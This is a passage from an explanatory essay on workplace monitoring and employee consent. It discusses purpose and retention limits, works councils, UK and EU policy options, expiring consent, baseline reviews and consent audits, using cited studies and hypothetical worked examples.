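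A legal limit also lasts only as long as lawmakers keep it. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes European Trade Union Institute research on the Digital Omnibus, a European Commission proposal to change the GDPR. The researchers conclude that it would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers, for example, have defended workers' rights by using their right to request their data. But lawmakers would have to vote on such a change in public, whereas people's expectations can fall without anyone deciding that they should.

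### Limits on purpose and retention

A purpose limit works only if the purpose is narrow enough for someone to notice a breach. "Improving productivity" is too broad because it would permit nearly anything. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation paper on workplace monitoring, gives the example of driver-facing cameras. An employer should state whether the cameras are for improving road safety, lowering insurance costs or judging performance.

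An acceptable purpose for monitoring can hide others. A review by Ethical Systems, a business-ethics research group, describes how the Daily Telegraph put heat and motion sensors at its journalists' desks. The company at first said they were for sustainability, and uses closer to surveillance emerged only gradually. It removed the sensors after pressure from staff, their union and the public. A written limit from the start, such as reporting only how many desks on each floor were empty, would have given the journalists a specific commitment to hold the company to.

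Postal workers have asked for a limit of this kind. According to Organise's *Stop constant monitoring at Royal Mail*, a petition with 14,265 signatures, handheld devices alert managers when a worker stops for as little as two minutes. The petition asks Royal Mail not to use the devices for performance management, and to check footage or monitoring data only when necessary, for example after an incident. It doesn't ask the company to withdraw the devices.

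Retention limits are a useful backup because nobody can find a new use for a deleted recording. Suppose the recorder in the 400-employee office takes a screenshot every ten minutes, or 48 per employee in an eight-hour day. That makes 19,200 a day and about 4.2 million in a year of 220 working days. If the employer deletes each screenshot after 21 working days, it never holds more than about 403,000. A leak would expose roughly a tenth as many screenshots as it would if the employer kept a full year's, and a manager who thought of a new score in December couldn't apply it to screenshots from March.

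Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act already requires private companies to destroy fingerprints and face scans once the original purpose for collecting them has been met, or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

Deletion can hurt workers too. A recording may be the best proof that a clerk's AI agent made a mistake she is accused of, or that she worked unpaid overtime. Employers can let either side preserve a recording for a dispute. AI companies can also build limits into a product that customers can't remove, as Microsoft did when it stopped administrators from turning on Recall for their staff. Deletion is less useful once a developer has trained a model on the data, so limits on training have to be in place beforehand.

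### Agreement through works councils and unions

A worker who fears refusing alone may be willing to refuse through a representative. In Germany, employees at many companies elect a works council to represent them. The employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor behaviour or performance, and if they can't agree, a conciliation committee decides.

*An expanded view on electronic monitoring* (Siegel, König and Jörg, 2025) tested whether giving workers more power in this way also makes monitoring easier to live with. The participants were blue-collar workers from 29 industrial organisations in south-west Germany. The abstract counts 365 of them, but the methods section, the table of participants and the analysis all use 391. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who left more than 20% of the answers blank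 but later decided to keep everyone, so 365 may come from the original plan.

Workers reported that their organisations used an average of 5.7 out of 15 monitoring techniques, such as recording how fast they worked. In organisations where staff reported one more technique on average, self-rated stress was about 0.10 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5 (95% credible interval 0.03 to 0.18). Among colleagues in the same organisation, the link was weaker and may not exist. Monitoring had no clear link with job satisfaction or engagement.

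The researchers expected monitoring to be linked to a smaller increase in stress where supervisors consulted their teams or the works council had more influence. They found no reliable evidence of either pattern, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule either out. When they compared organisations, each extra point of works council influence could have changed the effect of a monitoring technique by anything from −0.24 to +0.30, a range much larger than the effect itself.

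Works councils didn't seem to reduce the amount of monitoring either. Workers reported an average of 5.82 techniques in organisations with a works council and 5.59 in those without. The paper's results section reports that more influential works councils were associated with more monitoring, but its discussion section reports no influence. The figure is 1.05, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.33. It looks like a ratio, where 1 means no difference. If so, the discussion section is right, because the interval includes 1.

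Works councils may be useful in a way that a stress score can't measure. Employees with a works council were more likely to think their employer used monitoring to control them (2.61 against 2.06 on a five-point scale). Siegel and colleagues suggest that works councils may give staff a more realistic idea of new technology than management does. If so, a works council can improve people's understanding, which meaningful consent requires, while making them like the monitoring less.

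All of this comes from one survey at one time, so it can't show what caused what. Germany also restricts monitoring in companies with no works council, so a works council has less to add. An OECD experiment in three German firms was more encouraging. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) reports that consulting workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality. An experiment is better evidence of cause than a survey, but three firms is a very small sample.

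Timing probably matters more than the number of meetings. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers have no real influence if they hear about a system shortly before installation. By then the employer has usually paid for it. Consulting workers earlier causes delay, and the UK government notes in its consultation paper that the time needed could deter employers from adopting useful technology.

Representatives can also fail the people they represent. They may accept a recorder in exchange for a pay rise, and they work under the same software as their colleagues, so they can get used to it too. They cannot consent for the 20 employees who never clicked "agree". A collective agreement works better as a limit on what the employer may ask of individuals than as a substitute for their consent.

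### What lawmakers are considering

In the UK, the Labour Party promised before it took office to make new workplace surveillance subject to consultation and negotiation. The government put three options to the public between 8 July and 30 September 2026:

- **Option A** is a statutory code of practice, which employment tribunals would take into account.
- **Option B** is a legal duty to consult and negotiate with unions or elected representatives when an employer introduces or significantly changes monitoring.
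- **Option C** is guidance with no legal force.

Option A would help mainly people who have already lost their jobs or suffered discrimination. Suppose a tribunal awards £20,000 to a worker dismissed on the basis of keystroke logs, and finds that her employer unreasonably ignored the code. The tribunal could increase the award by up to 25%, or £5,000. A colleague who still has her job and objects to the logging would have no claim.

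Option B would reach her earlier, though the employer could still go ahead without agreement. Its weak point is the word "significantly". The UK government notes that monitoring often arrives through pilots, updates and gradual expansion, which makes it hard to tell when the duty applies. Employers would also have a reason to keep each change just small enough to avoid the duty, so a law meant to prevent privacy nicks could encourage them.

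Unions prefer Option B. *Make Work Pay*, the response from the TUC, the UK's main federation of unions, cites a 2020 survey of 7,500 members of the union Prospect. More than 70% had no confidence in how their employers involved them in decisions about technology. CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU response to government consultation on workplace monitoring technologies* (2026) asks for consultation before an employer buys a system. *Workplace Monitoring Technologies Consultation*, from the BRC, the retail employers' association, reports that the government originally planned to present Option A as its lead proposal.

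None of the government's 2026 options requires each worker's consent. In August 2023, a parliamentary committee recommended requiring employers to obtain consent as well as consult, according to Computer Weekly's *Workplace monitoring needs worker consent, says select committee*. The government stated no preference among its options and left open the possibility of doing nothing. Hodge (2026) reported in *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools* that it was still considering the matter on 3 December.

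The European Commission is preparing a Quality Jobs Act with a chapter on algorithmic management. At the end of November, its executive vice-president Roxana Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on it. Aloisi and De Stefano want the Act to ban intrusive surveillance, guarantee independent human review and keep employers responsible for software they buy. They point out that none of the GDPR, the AI Act and the EU's law on platform work covers every algorithmic management tool in conventional jobs, and that a system can satisfy data protection rules while setting unreasonable targets.

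In 2025, California's legislature passed SB 7, which would have required employers to tell workers about automated systems used in employment decisions and barred them from relying solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that the notice requirements would cover even innocuous tools. The bill dealt with how employers use data more than whether they may record it, so it would not have stopped the recording of the 400 employees.

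### Consent that expires

Consent usually lasts until someone withdraws it, which favours whoever benefits from people forgetting they gave it. If consent expires, for example after a year, the recorder switches off unless the employee agrees again. The recording then stops without any action from an employee who no longer notices it or doesn't want to approach her manager.

The GDPR sets no time limit on consent, although the European Data Protection Board recommends refreshing it at appropriate intervals. France's data protection regulator recommends that websites remember a visitor's answer about cookies for six months. Android phones withdraw permissions from apps that their owners haven't opened for a few months. This protects people from apps they have forgotten, but not from apps they use every day without thinking, and an office recorder is more like an app in daily use.

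Employees can easily slip into renewing consent without thinking. An employee who uses ten monitored programs that each ask monthly gets 120 requests a year and will soon stop reading them. She is more likely to pay attention to one yearly request that covers all ten programs and lets her answer separately for each purpose. Switching the recorder off for a few weeks before asking also helps, because she then answers from a baseline of not being recorded.

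Consent that expires works for optional uses, such as training an AI agent or coaching an employee, but not for security logs, because someone stealing customer data would let their consent lapse. An employer that can't tolerate gaps should rely on another legal basis and tell staff so. There seems to be no published trial of expiring consent at work, so the right interval is a guess.

### Review against a written baseline

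A reviewer who compares monitoring only with the previous year's level can miss a large cumulative change, for example if an employer shortens the interval between screenshots by a fifth every year.

| | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes between screenshots | 10 | 8 | 6.4 | 3.3 |
| Screenshots per person per day | 48 | 60 | 75 | 146 |
| Increase on the year before | – | 25% | 25% | 25% |
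| Increase on the baseline | – | 25% | 56% | 205% |

Each year's increase looks moderate, and staff may barely notice it. If the employer had agreed at the start that anything more than 50% above the baseline needed fresh approval, the reviewer would have stopped the process in the second year.

The baseline should be a short document, written before installation, that records what the software captures, why, who can see the data and how long the employer keeps it. It should also include the answers staff gave at the time, so that a later reviewer doesn't have to rely only on current attitudes. An employer that has used monitoring software for ten years can't recover its original baseline, so it should ask what it would need to collect if it were starting now.

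Reviewers can also grow lenient. The people who checked AI agents' code approved more of it as they gained experience, though better code may explain part of the rise. It would help to change the reviewer every few years and to include someone who has never worked under a recorder. The reviewer also needs the power to stop the monitoring, or at least to publish her findings, because an employer can ignore a private report.

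### Auditing the 380 agreements

The employer can check whether its 95% acceptance rate reflects meaningful consent by having an outside body question the 380 people who clicked "agree". The outside body asks them, without showing them the form again, what the recorder captures and what would happen to them if they refused.

Suppose 40% of these 380 people, or 152, can say what is recorded, and half of those, or 76, believe they could refuse without consequences. Then at most 76 of the 400 staff, or 19%, have given meaningful consent.

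Some of the other 304 may have agreed willingly. Of these 304, 228 couldn't say what the recorder captures, and some might agree again once they knew. The remaining 76 knew but thought they would lose something by refusing, and more information won't help them unless the employer changes what happens to people who refuse.

Even 19% may be an overestimate, because the two questions don't cover whether people know how to withdraw or which purpose they had in mind. The 76 could also be wrong that refusing has no consequences, for example if the 20 people who never clicked have since had worse shifts.

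The UK consultation asks workers how well their employer's information helps them understand the monitoring. A worker who wrongly thinks the recorder ignores private messages might answer "very well". Asking her to list what the recorder captures would reveal the mistake.

The employer should repeat the audit every year with the same questions. The results might look like this, with a staff of 400 throughout:

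| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 380 | 388 | 300 |
| Agreed and can say what is recorded | 152 | 97 | 240 |
| Also believe refusing costs nothing | 76 | 60 | 180 |
| Share of all staff | 19% | 15% | 45% |

In the second year, more people agree but fewer know what they are agreeing to, as one would expect if they were becoming habituated. The employer then shows everyone a day of their own recordings and guarantees that people who refuse keep the same duties and pay. Agreement falls by 88 people in the third year, which a manager judged on the first row would regard as a failure, even though meaningful consent triples.

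A larger company could question a random sample. If the outside body asked 100 of the 380, its estimate of the share who passed both questions would usually be within about seven percentage points of the true figure.

Some changes shouldn't wait for the yearly audit. The UK consultation suggests several possible triggers for consulting staff, and most of them would also serve here:

- the employer adds a new tool, or a supplier's update adds a new kind of data;
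- managers start using the recordings for pay, discipline or dismissal;
- the employer wants to train an AI model on them;
- someone new gains access, inside or outside the company;
- the employer keeps recordings for longer than the baseline allows;
- a leak occurs, or a set number of staff ask for a review.

Supplier updates are the easiest to miss because they may take effect without anyone in the office making a decision. Ordinary office software can also include monitoring features, as Privacy International found with Microsoft's, so an employer that reviews only dedicated monitoring products would miss them.

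### Workers who want to be monitored

Fixed rules can override people with good reasons to want monitoring. A driver may want a camera that proves she didn't cause a crash. A home worker may want a log of her hours because her manager doubts that she works them. Siegel and colleagues point out that a time clock can signal distrust or give workers a way to get credit for extra work. Even the CWU Eastern No5 Branch, which describes its members' experience of monitoring as overwhelmingly negative, accepts that monitoring can bring benefits, such as alerts about nearby hazards.

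Monitoring can also save someone's job. The Ethical Systems review describes a programmer who kept missing deadlines. The data showed that he worked mostly alone and rarely asked colleagues for help, so his employer trained him instead of dismissing him, and his work improved dramatically. (The review admits that the employer could have discovered this in other ways.)

A narrower tool would often meet the worker's need. A time clock proves her hours without photographing her screen, and a hazard alert requires her location only while she is on site. The review describes an employee at the money-transfer company Intermex who was tracked 24 hours a day by an app on her phone. She asked to be tracked only during working hours, but the company refused because clients might call at any time. She deleted the app and lost her job. A rule against tracking people off duty would have protected her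 while still letting workers prove their hours.

Rules can require monitoring that protects workers. In 2019, in a case that a Spanish union brought against Deutsche Bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that member states must make employers set up a system to measure daily working time. Without a record of their hours, workers struggle to prove unpaid overtime.

Another answer is to let workers record themselves and keep the data. But workers who choose to share their records can put pressure on everyone else to do the same. Suppose five colleagues worked 36, 38, 40, 42 and 44 hours last week, and their manager assumes that anyone who keeps her record private worked the average, 40. The two who worked more than that share their records. The average among the other three is 38, so the one who worked 40 shares hers as well. That leaves an average of 37, and the one who worked 38 follows. The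 manager can then infer that the last person worked the least, so refusing to share no longer protects her, even though nobody was forced to share.

A rule can prevent this by letting a worker use her record to claim pay for unpaid hours while forbidding managers to compare staff by their records or by whether they have shared them. The rule restricts only the employer, so the worker can still decide whether to share her record.

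The benefits that volunteers report also don't show what everyone would gain. At Springbuk, employees who chose to wear a subsidised fitness tracker and used it for at least half of the programme had 45.6% lower healthcare costs. But these employees may have been healthier or more motivated to begin with, and the figure comes from Fitbit, which makes the trackers.

The ban on emotion recognition at work will still deny some workers something they want. The Commission's guidelines let a call-centre agent train with software that rates how angry she sounds, but only if the results aren't shared with HR and don't affect her assessment or promotion. She can't use good scores to argue for a promotion, even if she understands the software fully and could refuse it without penalty. Lawmakers justified the ban by citing the imbalance of power at work and doubts about whether such systems can read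 emotions. Better technology might resolve the doubts, but the concern about power would remain, because an employer that could count good scores in her favour could also hold missing scores against her colleagues.
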